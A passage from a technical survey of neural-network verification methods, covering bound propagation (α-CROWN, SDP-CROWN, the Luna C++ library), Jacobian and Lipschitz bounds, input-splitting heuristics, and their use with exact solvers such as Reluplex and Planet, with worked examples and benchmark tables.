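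The gap comes from relaxing each neuron separately, using only the range of its own input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU over an interval, so no method that relaxes neurons one at a time in this way can give tighter bounds than the linear program, given the same intervals. α-CROWN gives the same bounds as the linear program when it uses the best slopes.

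To measure how much the limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the intermediate bounds, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. This took more than 22 CPU-years. They used the solutions to certify how much an image can change without the network misclassifying it. The certified changes were only slightly larger than those from an earlier fast method, while attacks succeeded only with changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. Attacks don't always find the smallest harmful change, which may explain part of that gap, but there was also a substantial gap between the certified changes and the results of an exact verifier.

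*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the limit while still relaxing neurons one at a time. It relaxes each neuron over the box of all its inputs instead of over the range of their weighted sum. In the running network, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1 imply ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives N ≤ 2, the true maximum, which proves the property.

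### Cost against linear programming

The backward pass uses the same kind of matrix operations as running or training a network, so it suits GPUs better than linear programming does, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN*. Even without a GPU, CROWN was orders of magnitude faster than linear programming and Reluplex on small networks when Zhang and colleagues ran it on a single core of a 2.0 GHz Intel Skylake processor. It handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

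*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports running times for three networks on a machine with one Tesla V100 GPU and two Xeon Gold 6138 processors. Its linear programming method solves a linear program for every hidden neuron to get the tightest intermediate bounds.

| Network | α-CROWN, time per image | Linear programming, time per image | Approximate ratio | Images verified, α-CROWN / linear programming |
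|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.2 s | 75 s | 60 | 1.5% / 9% |
| Small convolutional, digits | 17 s | 0.6 h | 130 | 0% / 10% |
| Convolutional, photographs | 5.8 s | 0.3 h | 190 | 24.5% / 24.5% |

The extra time improved precision somewhat on the first two networks and not at all on the third. In a conference poster, Xu and colleagues reported a speed advantage of about 100 times for CROWN, without naming the hardware. The advantage is smaller when the bounds are part of a complete search, which also involves other computation. On one GPU, Xu and colleagues' verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic search that used linear programs.

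### Luna, a C++ implementation

Most verifiers that use α-CROWN rely on the Python library auto_LiRPA. It computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents what it calls the first C++ implementation.

Luna is written in C++, so Marabou and some other C++ solvers can link it directly. To call a Python library, they would have to start a Python interpreter and pass data between the two languages. Marabou's default bound method, DeepPoly, has no tunable slopes, so Luna would give Marabou tighter bounds and a way to compute them on a GPU. LeCates and Wu describe integrating Luna into Marabou as ongoing work.

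The comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA covered 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 competition. Both tools took 20 optimisation steps with the same step size and had 300 seconds per instance. The CPU runs used 40 cores, and the GPU runs added one NVIDIA A100. The table gives average results for six of the sets, with Luna first in each pair. A smaller width means tighter bounds.

| Benchmark | Width of output bounds (GPU runs) | Seconds on CPU | Seconds on GPU |
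|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp, sentence classification | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.47 / 5.10 | 2.27 / 8.38 |
| acasxu, aircraft collision avoidance | 863.74 / 879.27 | 1.41 / 6.19 | 3.94 / 13.06 |
| linearizenn, controller approximation | 43.44 / 48.35 | 2.96 / 6.59 | 4.95 / 11.92 |
| cora, image classification | 12,073.44 / 12,067.99 | 8.37 / 9.53 | 5.25 / 11.93 |
| tllverifybench, lattice networks | 293.12 / 303.24 | 18.63 / 45.03 | 14.45 / 21.22 |
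| cifar100, image classification | 4.23 / 4.23 | 44.88 / 136.59 | 13.32 / 25.37 |

On the CPU, Luna's bounds were tighter on five of the 11 sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The largest difference was on linearizenn, where its intervals were about 10% narrower. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences partly to Luna always using the tightest intermediate bounds found so far. The search for slopes can loosen a hidden neuron's bounds if that tightens the output bounds at that step.

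Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances on the CPU, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Most of the difference came from the larger cifar100 networks, on which auto_LiRPA always ran out of time. On the GPU, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, depending on the benchmark.

Much of Luna's speed-up on small networks comes from faster start-up. On two tiny test networks, a complete run took 0.53 seconds with Luna and about 4.8 seconds with auto_LiRPA. This difference accounts for nearly all of Luna's lead on safenlp and acasxu in the CPU runs. A verifier can load the library once and then compute bounds for thousands of subproblems, so the times on larger networks better indicate how much time a solver would save. Both tools also ran slower on the GPU for the smallest networks.

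Luna supports fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, addition, subtraction, and operations that reshape or select data. Its linear bounds have tunable slopes for ReLU and fixed slopes for the sigmoid. It doesn't yet support softmax or products of two variables, which transformers need. Like other current tools, it computes in floating point, and it can't yet produce proofs for a separate checker.

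### Tighter relaxations

Chiu and colleagues address input regions that are Euclidean balls rather than boxes. Standard bound propagation encloses the ball in a box when it computes its linear bounds. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, and the bounds can be looser by the same factor. Semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can account for how the inputs limit one another, but their running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

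SDP-CROWN uses the theory of semidefinite programs without solving them. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and computes a better constant term, tuning only one extra parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer and a ball of radius ρ centred at 0, the constant in the lower bound changes from −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the negative slopes to −ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares.

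The same formula applies to the running network. The two hidden inputs satisfy z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 4, so they lie in a ball of radius 2. An upper bound on N corresponds to a lower bound on −N, whose two slopes are −½. The constant in the bound on N therefore falls from 2 to √2, giving N ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.42, which proves N ≤ 2.5.

On a photograph classifier with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the test images, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN, and on eight of the nine networks tested it took between 1.3 and 3.2 times as long. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to limit how much they magnify changes in the input, so these results may not carry over to ordinary networks. On the smallest network, a full semidefinite program was much more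 precise than SDP-CROWN, verifying 53% of images compared with 32.5%, but it took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds.

Multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once. In the running network, one such inequality bounds the sum of f₁ − z₁/2 and f₂ − z₂/2. The separate upper lines limit each term to 1, and so the sum to 2. But across the four phase combinations, the sum equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁, so it never exceeds 1. This gives N ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is again the true maximum. With only two neurons, checking every phase combination takes as much work as solving the problem exactly. In a larger network, the verifier checks the combinations only for a small group of neurons and can then use the resulting inequality when bounding the rest.

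The method of Shmuel and Katz generates 4 inequalities for a group of two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Because the number grows so quickly, they choose only two or three neurons from one layer. They do this only before Marabou starts its search, because repeating the step for every subproblem would take too long. With a limit of 14,100 seconds per query on dual-core machines, this partial version solved 301 of 344 queries. A version that applied the inequalities to nearly all neurons solved only 94, since computing them used up most of the available time. On many easy queries, Marabou with DeepPoly alone was faster than the partial version, because DeepPoly was already sufficient and the extra inequalities only added computation.

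## Jacobian bounds and what a search can do with them

Bound propagation can compute bounds on a network's derivatives as well as its outputs. A verifier can use the derivative bounds to bound the output, remove an input from the problem, or decide which input range to split.

The Jacobian is a product of fixed weight matrices and 0/1 phase matrices, such as W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ for two hidden layers, so it varies over the input region only through the phases of unstable neurons. For the running network, it is

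J = (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂).

On the full box, J₁ lies between 0 and 2 and J₂ between −1 and 1.

The Clarke Jacobian is also defined on the diagonals of the square, where the ordinary gradient is undefined. At such a kink, it is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. At the origin, where the four triangles meet, this set is the filled square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The methods below let an unstable phase take any value between 0 and 1, which covers these averages, so their bounds also hold at the kinks.

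### From intervals to linear bounds

The derivative bound that requires the least computation is the product of the weight matrices' norms, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This product does not depend on the input region and is usually very loose.

Interval back-propagation takes the region into account. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) use it in ReluVal, a verifier they present in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. It works as follows:

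1. Start with the weights of the output layer.
2. Multiply each entry by the phase of its neuron, which is 0 if the neuron is inactive, 1 if it is active, and the interval from 0 to 1 if it is unstable.
3. Multiply the resulting intervals by the layer's weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in the same year, also bounds the Jacobian of a ReLU network layer by layer.

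Intervals lose the links between different paths through the network. Take

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(2 − x) − 2.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The neuron with input 2 − x is always active. Let d be the phase of the neuron with input x, and e the phase of the outer neuron. Both neurons are unstable, so d and e can each be 0 or 1. The derivative is e(d − 1), which can only be −1 or 0. Interval back-propagation gives the path through the first inner neuron a range of 0 to 1, and the path through the second a range of −1 to 0. Their sum ranges from −1 to 1 because the two ranges are added as if they were independent, although both paths contain the same e.

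The recursive algorithm RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) preserves some of these links. In the example, e is never negative, so the derivative is largest at d = 1 for any value of e. RecurJac therefore fixes d at 1 for the upper bound. Both inner neurons then have known phases, and their combined weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the derivative is at most 0. For the lower bound, RecurJac fixes d at 0 and gets −e, which is at least −1. These bounds give the exact range, −1 to 0, and show that g never increases.

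In a deeper network, RecurJac looks for neurons at which the derivative of the output has a known sign. It fixes their phases at the worst case, merges the weights on either side and repeats the calculation on the resulting shallower network. Where the sign is unknown, it uses intervals instead. Zhang and colleagues state that this takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with H layers. RecurJac also handles smooth activation functions whose slope is never negative and has an upper limit. For example, the sigmoid's slope peaks at ¼ when the input is 0 and falls on both sides, so an interval for the neuron's input gives an interval for its slope.

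Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace the remaining intervals with lines in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They treat the calculation of the Clarke Jacobian as an extension of the network and run linear bound propagation backwards through both. The new difficulty is the product Jd, where J is a derivative from a later layer, between L and U, and d is an unstable phase. When L < 0 < U, they use

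L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ Jd ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

The upper line is the same one CROWN uses to bound a ReLU from above. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. They also show that replacing these lines with the constants L and U turns their method into RecurJac.

The lines help when J appears more than once. Suppose J lies between −1 and 1 and reaches the input along two paths, one through an unstable neuron with weight 1 and one through an active neuron with weight −1. The total is Jd − J, which lies between −1 and 1. RecurJac bounds the two terms separately and gets −2 to 2. The upper line gives Jd ≤ (J + 1)/2, so the total is at most (1 − J)/2, which is at most 1. The lower line similarly gives a lower bound of −1.

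### Lipschitz constants and branching

Many of these papers combine the derivative bounds into a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to the input within a region. If we measure an input change by the largest change in any single input, the constant for one output is the largest value of |J₁| + |J₂| + … over the region. For the running network, the separate bounds on J₁ and J₂ give 2 + 1 = 3. The true constant is 2, because |J₁| + |J₂| is at most 2 on every triangle.

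The linear method also gives 3 at first, but branch and bound improves it. Splitting on the first neuron has these effects:

- If the neuron is active, J = (1 + d₂, 1 − d₂). Neither entry is negative, so the sum of the absolute values is exactly 2.
- If it is inactive, J = (d₂, −d₂), and the sum is 2d₂, which is at most 2.

One split therefore gives the exact constant. Separate intervals for J₁ and J₂ would still give 3 in the active case, because J₁ can be 2 and J₂ can be 1, though not at the same time.

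In larger networks, Shi and colleagues repeatedly take the subproblems with the loosest bounds and split each on an unstable neuron. They choose the neuron by estimating how much its relaxation loosens the bound. The search can stop at any time, and the loosest remaining bound then holds for the whole region.

### Products of smooth derivatives

With smooth activation functions, the derivative of each layer varies continuously, and the chain rule multiplies these varying quantities together. A McCormick relaxation encloses such a product between linear functions. If a lies between a̲ and a̅, and b between b̲ and b̅, then (a − a̲)(b − b̲) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives the first of two lower bounds, and the same argument at the upper limits gives the other:

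ab ≥ a̲b + ab̲ − a̲b̲, and ab ≥ a̅b + ab̅ − a̅b̅.

Pairing a lower limit with an upper one gives two upper bounds:

ab ≤ a̅b + ab̲ − a̅b̲, and ab ≤ a̲b + ab̅ − a̲b̅.

For example, let a = 1 + s and b = 2 − s, where s runs from 0 to 1. Both factors lie between 1 and 2, so interval multiplication bounds the product between 1 and 4. Both McCormick lower bounds equal 2. The upper bounds are 3 − s and 2 + s, and their average is 2.5. The relaxation therefore bounds the product between 2 and 2.5, close to its true range of 2 to 2.25. These bounds are tighter than the interval bounds because the relaxation keeps a and b as functions of the same s.

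Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use this relaxation in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* to check functions that certify the safety of a controlled system. They first bound the derivative of each activation function by lines. Then, starting at the last layer, they multiply the layer derivatives together one at a time and relax each product. Before each multiplication, they rewrite the later layer's derivative in terms of the earlier layer's inputs, using linear bounds already computed in the forward pass. This bounds every entry of the Jacobian by affine functions of the network's input.

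Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds. Vertovec and colleagues weight the two bounds equally throughout their experiments but note that a verifier could tune the weights as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. A GPU can compute the bounds for many input regions at once.

### Measured tightness and time

The 2018 experiments compared RecurJac with Fast-Lip. On networks with 7 to 10 layers, RecurJac's local Lipschitz constants were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's when the input region was small. On the largest network, a 10-layer photograph classifier, computing one constant on one CPU core took 2.4 seconds with Fast-Lip (called "FastLin" in the sentence reporting the timings) and 10.5 seconds with RecurJac. Two versions of RecurJac that work from the input towards the output took one hour and five hours.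 Their bounds were sometimes tighter, but they have to track a separate derivative for each input or first-layer neuron.

The 2022 experiments of Shi and colleagues also included LipMIP, which computes the exact Lipschitz constant by mixed-integer programming, and LipBaB, which combines interval bounds with branch and bound. The table gives the Lipschitz bound (smaller is tighter) and the running time for three networks.

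| Method | Small synthetic task, 64 neurons per hidden layer | Fully connected, digits | Convolutional, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 33.02 in 0.01 s | 3,257 in under 0.01 s | 80,240 in under 0.01 s |
| RecurJac | 20.25 in 17 s | 1,091 in 0.2 s | 12,515 in 115 s |
| Shi and colleagues, no branching | 17.45 in 6 s | 688 in 5 s | 5,473 in 8 s |
| Shi and colleagues, with branching | 16.30 in 14 s | 397 in 52 s | 5,459 in 60 s |
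| LipBaB | 30.59 in 63 s | 948 in 63 s | no result |
| LipMIP, stopped at its time limit | 102.64 in 1,000 s | 14,219 in 121 s | no result |

Branching helped a lot on the fully connected digit network and hardly at all on the convolutional one, where the search was probably still far from complete after a minute. On a smaller synthetic network that LipMIP could solve, the exact Lipschitz constant was 12.13. RecurJac gave a bound of 12.38, and the linear method gave 12.28 without branching.

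RecurJac is sometimes tighter than the linear method. On a network of depth 2, RecurJac gave 15.45 and the linear method 16.00 without branching, while the exact value was 15.42. The optimality theorem concerns the relaxation of each neuron and does not guarantee the best final bound. At depth 8, the linear method gave 35.64, much tighter than RecurJac's 195.16. RecurJac's bound there was looser than even the simple product of norms, 180.87, despite the extra computation.

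Derivative bounds also loosen as the input region grows. When Shi and colleagues increased the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 for the network in the first column of the table, their bound without branching rose from 17.45 to 40.34, which is worse than the product of norms.

On larger photograph classifiers, the linear method's constants were about 4 to 28 times smaller than those from RecurJac's relaxation, but still very large. For one six-layer network, the constant fell from 12.5 million to 1.05 million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a constant of 1.05 million still allows an output to change by about 4,000 when every pixel changes by 1/255. Such a bound is too loose to prove much about the classifier's decisions. Shi and colleagues also say their method is hard to scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers.

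### Bounding the output

A bound on the derivatives gives a bound on the output through the mean-value inequality. Choose a point c in the region, compute f(c), and add the most that the output can rise on the way from c to x:

f(x) ≤ f(c) + Σ max|Jᵢ| · |xᵢ − cᵢ|.

For the running network with c at the origin, this gives N ≤ 0 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. That is no better than CROWN's bound and too weak to prove N ≤ 2.5. The bound is loose because it adds the largest |J₁| to the largest |J₂|, although no point has both. Using the Lipschitz constant of 2 found by one split gives N ≤ 2, the true maximum.

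The bound is exact when the box lies within one activation region and c is the centre of the box. On the smaller box with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, both neurons are active and J = (2, 0). The centre is (0.75, 0), where N = 1.5, so N ≤ 1.5 + 2·0.25 = 2.

For a classifier, f can be the correct label's score minus another label's score. If this margin is m at the original image and its local Lipschitz constant is L, no change to the image smaller than m/L can reverse the order of the two labels, as long as the changed image stays within the region where L is valid. The smallest m/L over all the other labels gives a radius within which the classifier's answer stays the same.

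Zhang and colleagues tighten this bound by using smaller constants near the original input. They divide the radius into short steps, multiply the length of each step by a Lipschitz constant for that radius, and add the results. Around the point (1, 0), the example network has J = (2, 0) up to a radius of 0.5, so the constant there is 2. Beyond that radius, the separate limits give 3. The output can therefore change by at most 0.5·2 + 0.5·3 = 2.5 within a radius of 1, compared with 3 if the larger constant were used throughout.

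With 30 such steps, they certified an average radius of 0.0226 for an ordinary three-layer digit classifier, compared with 0.0180 for Fast-Lip. These figures cover changes that would switch the prediction from the correct label to its closest competitor. For a four-layer network trained to resist attacks, the average radius was 0.0735, compared with 0.0423 for Fast-Lip. The larger gap fits their observation that Fast-Lip's bounds weaken quickly with depth.

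### Removing an input

Knowing that a derivative has a fixed sign can help a verifier more than knowing its size. If the output never falls as xᵢ rises, it reaches its maximum with xᵢ at the upper limit and its minimum with xᵢ at the lower limit. The verifier can then fix xᵢ at the relevant limit, which leaves one fewer dimension to search and often makes more neurons stable.

The bound J₁ ≥ 0 on the box is enough to prove the running property, N ≤ 2.5, without splitting on a neuron or an input and without solving a linear program. It implies that N reaches its maximum on the edge x₁ = 1. On this edge, the two hidden inputs are 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, which both range from 0 to 2. Both neurons are therefore stable and active, so N = (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2. Interval back-propagation is enough to show J₁ ≥ 0 here, so the proof needs none of the tighter methods.

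ReluVal keeps both endpoints of the range, so it can also check properties that set a lower bound on the output. For the running network, it would also check x₁ = −1, where neither hidden input rises above 0 and N = 0. When a property compares two outputs, the verifier needs the sign of the derivative of their difference, because two outputs can both rise and still change order.

The method fails when the output rises in one part of the region and falls in another. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. Its derivative is −1 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 0, so any valid bounds on the derivative over the whole interval must allow both signs. CROWN bounds the two neurons above by (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which sum to 1, the exact maximum of f. The mean-value bound also gives 1 if c = 0, but c = 0.5 gives a looser bound of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Output bounds and derivative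 bounds therefore succeed on different problems.

Tighter Jacobian bounds let a verifier prove that more partial derivatives have a fixed sign. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income and tested it on 100 people. For each person, they varied one feature over its full range and kept the others fixed. The table shows how often each method proved that the predicted score for high income rises with the feature.

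| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls with any feature. The remaining cases may include people for whom the score both rises and falls, as well as cases where the bounds were too loose.

A fixed sign also rules out stationary points, where every derivative is zero. Zhang and colleagues used this fact to study digit classifiers with 2 to 10 layers. They proved that the two-layer network had no stationary points anywhere in the input space. As they added layers, the radius around an image that they could certify as free of stationary points shrank steadily.

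### Choosing which input to split

When its bounds are inconclusive, ReluVal uses input splitting rather than case splitting on phases. It cuts the range of one input in half and analyses each half separately. Smaller ranges leave fewer neurons unstable and reduce the error from treating linked quantities as independent. Wang and colleagues prove that cutting every range into N equal parts shrinks the overestimate at least as fast as 1/N. With d inputs, however, this creates Nᵈ boxes, so it matters which ranges the verifier cuts.

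ReluVal splits the input with the largest smear value, which is the bound on the size of the output's derivative with respect to that input, multiplied by the width of the input's range. The smear value estimates how much of the output's variation that input could cause. In the running network, the derivative bounds are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and both ranges have width 2. The smear values are therefore 2·2 = 4 and 1·2 = 2, so ReluVal splits x₁.

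If CROWN then bounds each half, this turns out to be the better choice:

| Split at 0 | Bounds on N in the two halves | Halves still open for N ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.33 and 2.67 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2.67 and 2.67 | 2 |

Splitting the remaining half at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. CROWN therefore needs two input splits to prove the property without the monotonicity argument.

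### ReluVal and Reluplex on the aircraft networks

ReluVal bounds outputs with symbolic intervals, an earlier method related to CROWN that gives looser bounds. It keeps an exact linear formula for each stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, it replaces the lower formula with 0, and replaces the upper formula with a constant if that formula can be negative. If the output bound is inconclusive, ReluVal tests sample points for a counterexample before it splits again. It rounds all bounds outwards so that floating-point errors can't make them too tight.

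Wang and colleagues compared it with Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties from 2017. A ">" marks a total that includes timeouts.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, seconds | ReluVal, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
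| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

ReluVal's reported average speed-up over Reluplex is 200 times, but the gains vary too much for one average to describe them well. The ratio of the total times in the table is only about 6, because property 2 takes up most of ReluVal's total and shows almost no gain. On one of five additional properties, ReluVal was more than 24,000 times faster. ReluVal also ran many boxes in parallel on a multi-core server, which Reluplex's search could not easily do, so part of the advantage probably comes from the hardware. The comparison on property 2 leaves out two networks on which rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

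Using the derivative bounds to choose splits by smear value, instead of taking the inputs in order, reduced the average depth of the search tree by about 11% and the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because the number of boxes can double at each level. Using the bounds to check monotonicity reduced the average depth by only 0.5% and the running time by 17%, probably because interval back-propagation rarely determines a derivative's sign until the boxes are small. By then, the output bounds are often nearly tight enough to decide the property without the check.

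ReluVal also handled a digit classifier with 784 inputs, but only for tiny changes to the image. Out of 1,000 images, it proved 956 safe when each pixel could change by 1 and 721 when each could change by 2. As the permitted change grew further, the success rate dropped quickly and more runs timed out.

### The objection to gradient-guided splits

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that splitting by derivative bounds is often inefficient. The bound on a derivative may be very loose, and even if the derivative reaches it, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box. They also point out that the output bounds are loose because of the relaxations of unstable neurons, not because a derivative is large, so they choose splits that should tighten those relaxations.

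The verifier by Rubies-Royo and colleagues solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron to find the lower bound l and upper bound u on its input. The solver also returns shadow prices, which measure how fast the optimum changes as a constraint moves. The verifier uses them to estimate the new values of l and u after halving each input range in turn, without solving the programs again. It then splits the input that gives the smallest estimated total of u·|l| over the unstable neurons. This total is twice the combined area of the triangles between the ReLU graphs and their upper lines.

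They tested this rule against smear values on the ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of three hours per network. Both rules ran inside the same verifier, so the results compare the two splitting rules and do not measure the performance of ReluVal itself. The verifier used Python and the Gurobi optimiser, without parallel processing.

| Property | Boxes searched, smear rule | Boxes searched, shadow prices | Time with shadow prices, relative to smear rule |
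|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2, networks solved by both | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | >1,808, timeout | 1,210 | <0.68 |
| 7 | >1,269, timeout | >983, timeout | 1.0 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

Shadow prices saved time on eight of the ten properties, usually 8% to 32%. They also reduced the number of timeouts on property 2 from four to two. With the timeouts included, its box count fell from 17,619 to 6,927, and the total time fell by 44%. On property 8, the search with shadow prices covered more than twice as many boxes and took 22% longer. This property has a counterexample, so the result may depend partly on how early each search happened to reach it.

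These results support the claim that smear values often lead to poor splits, but the usual saving is modest. The new rule also has a weakness, because its score ignores how much each neuron affects the output. In the running network, splitting either input reduces the total of u·|l| from 8 to 4, so the score is the same for both. Splitting by smear value would select x₁, which settles half of the box at once. Shadow prices take almost no extra computation in a verifier that already solves linear programs, but ReluVal and CROWN avoid those programs and would first have to solve them in every box.

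## Settling ReLU phases before the exact search

Bound propagation can shorten an exact search by fixing ReLU phases before the search begins. The simplest combination takes four steps:

1. Propagate bounds from the input region to the input of every hidden neuron.
2. Replace each stable neuron with its linear form, f = b if it is active and f = 0 if it is inactive.
3. Give the exact solver the simplified network and the bounds on the unstable neurons.
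4. Let the solver split only on the unstable neurons.

On a smaller box with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.25, both hidden inputs of the example network lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Both neurons are therefore active, so N = 2x₁ and only one linear program remains, with a maximum of 2. On the full box, both neurons are unstable and all four phase combinations remain, so settling phases first does not shrink the search. On a box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1, the first neuron is active and the second is unstable, which leaves two cases.

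The solver's answer stays exact because the bounds are sound. If a neuron's lower bound is at least 0, no input in the region makes it inactive, so the case the solver skips is empty. The simplified network therefore has the same outputs and counterexamples as the original throughout the region. Loose bounds can cause unnecessary splits, but they never remove a case that contains an input. The simplified network is only valid on the region used to compute the bounds, so a query about a larger box needs new bounds.

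### Bounds that use the property

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, an early verifier of this kind. Planet starts with interval bounds and uses them to enclose each ReLU in a triangle. It then puts all the triangles into one linear program, together with the inequalities that define a counterexample. Planet minimises and maximises each node's value in this program to get tighter bounds, which give smaller triangles, and repeats this until the bounds barely change.

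Including the property when computing bounds can settle a query that ordinary bounds leave open. In the running network, a counterexample needs N ≥ 2.5. The upper lines of the two triangles give N ≤ x₁ + 2, so x₁ must be at least 0.5. Since x₂ lies between −1 and 1, both hidden inputs are then at least −0.5, instead of −2. With this new lower limit, each upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and their sum is 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so two rounds of tightening prove the property without a split. The tightened bounds hold for every counterexample, though not for every input in the region, which is enough for an exact answer because the solver only searches for counterexamples.

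If the query is still open, Planet starts a search in which a SAT solver chooses phases one at a time. After each choice, Planet propagates the bounds again, which may fix the phases of other neurons. Planet then solves a linear program to check whether the relaxation still has a solution with the phases chosen so far. If it doesn't, Planet records a conflict clause.

To keep the clause short, Planet searches for a small set of phases that already conflict. It allows every phase constraint to be violated by some amount and minimises a weighted sum of the violations. It then enforces the constraint with the largest violation, solves the program again, and repeats this until the program has no solution. Only the enforced phases go into the clause.

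Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The tests measured how far the six inputs could change around each of 100 examples without changing the prediction. This produced 500 queries, each with a one-hour limit. The SMT solver Yices and the optimiser Gurobi were too slow for practical use on the original queries, but both became much faster when given Planet's linear constraints. Yices was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi was slightly faster in most cases. Much of the gain therefore came from the constraints and did not depend on Planet's search.

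### Symbolic bounds for Reluplex

Planet solves two linear programs per node in every round to compute its bounds. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that needs less computation. Like ReluVal, it keeps an exact formula for each stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, it introduces a new variable between 0 and the neuron's upper bound.

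In one of their examples, x lies between 4 and 6 and y between 3 and 4. The two hidden neurons have inputs 2x + 3y and x − y, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. Intervals alone bound the output between 14 and 24. Neither input can be negative, so the output is exactly (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y, which lies between 16 and 22. On the full box of the running network, both neurons are unstable, so the method introduces two separate variables between 0 and 2. Its upper bound on N is then 4, the same as with intervals.

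Yang and colleagues gave these bounds to Reluplex and tested whether one ACAS Xu network keeps the same advisory throughout a box around each of five points. Computing the bounds took less than a second per query. The table gives the total solving time for the five points at each box size.

| Largest change to each input | Reluplex alone, seconds | Reluplex with bounds, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
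| 0.01 | 95 | 36 | 2.6 |
| 0.025 | 1,614 | 371 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 3,056 | 762 | 4.0 |
| 0.075 | 6,357 | 1,672 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 21,869 | 2,235 | 9.8 |

The total time fell from about 9.2 hours to 1.4 hours. The speedup factor was highest for the largest boxes, where Reluplex alone took longest. One query slowed from 39 to 45 seconds and another from 5 to 7 seconds. Both had counterexamples, which a search can find early by luck.

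Reluplex gave contradictory verdicts on one query, the fourth point with changes of up to 0.05. It reported a counterexample after 1,236 seconds on its own, but UNSAT after 442 seconds with the added bounds. Correct bounds can't change an exact answer, so one of these verdicts must be wrong. Rounding is a plausible cause, as it had also led Reluplex to report false counterexamples in the comparison with ReluVal. The overall speed-up is between six and seven times with or without this query.

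### Removing stable neurons from the network

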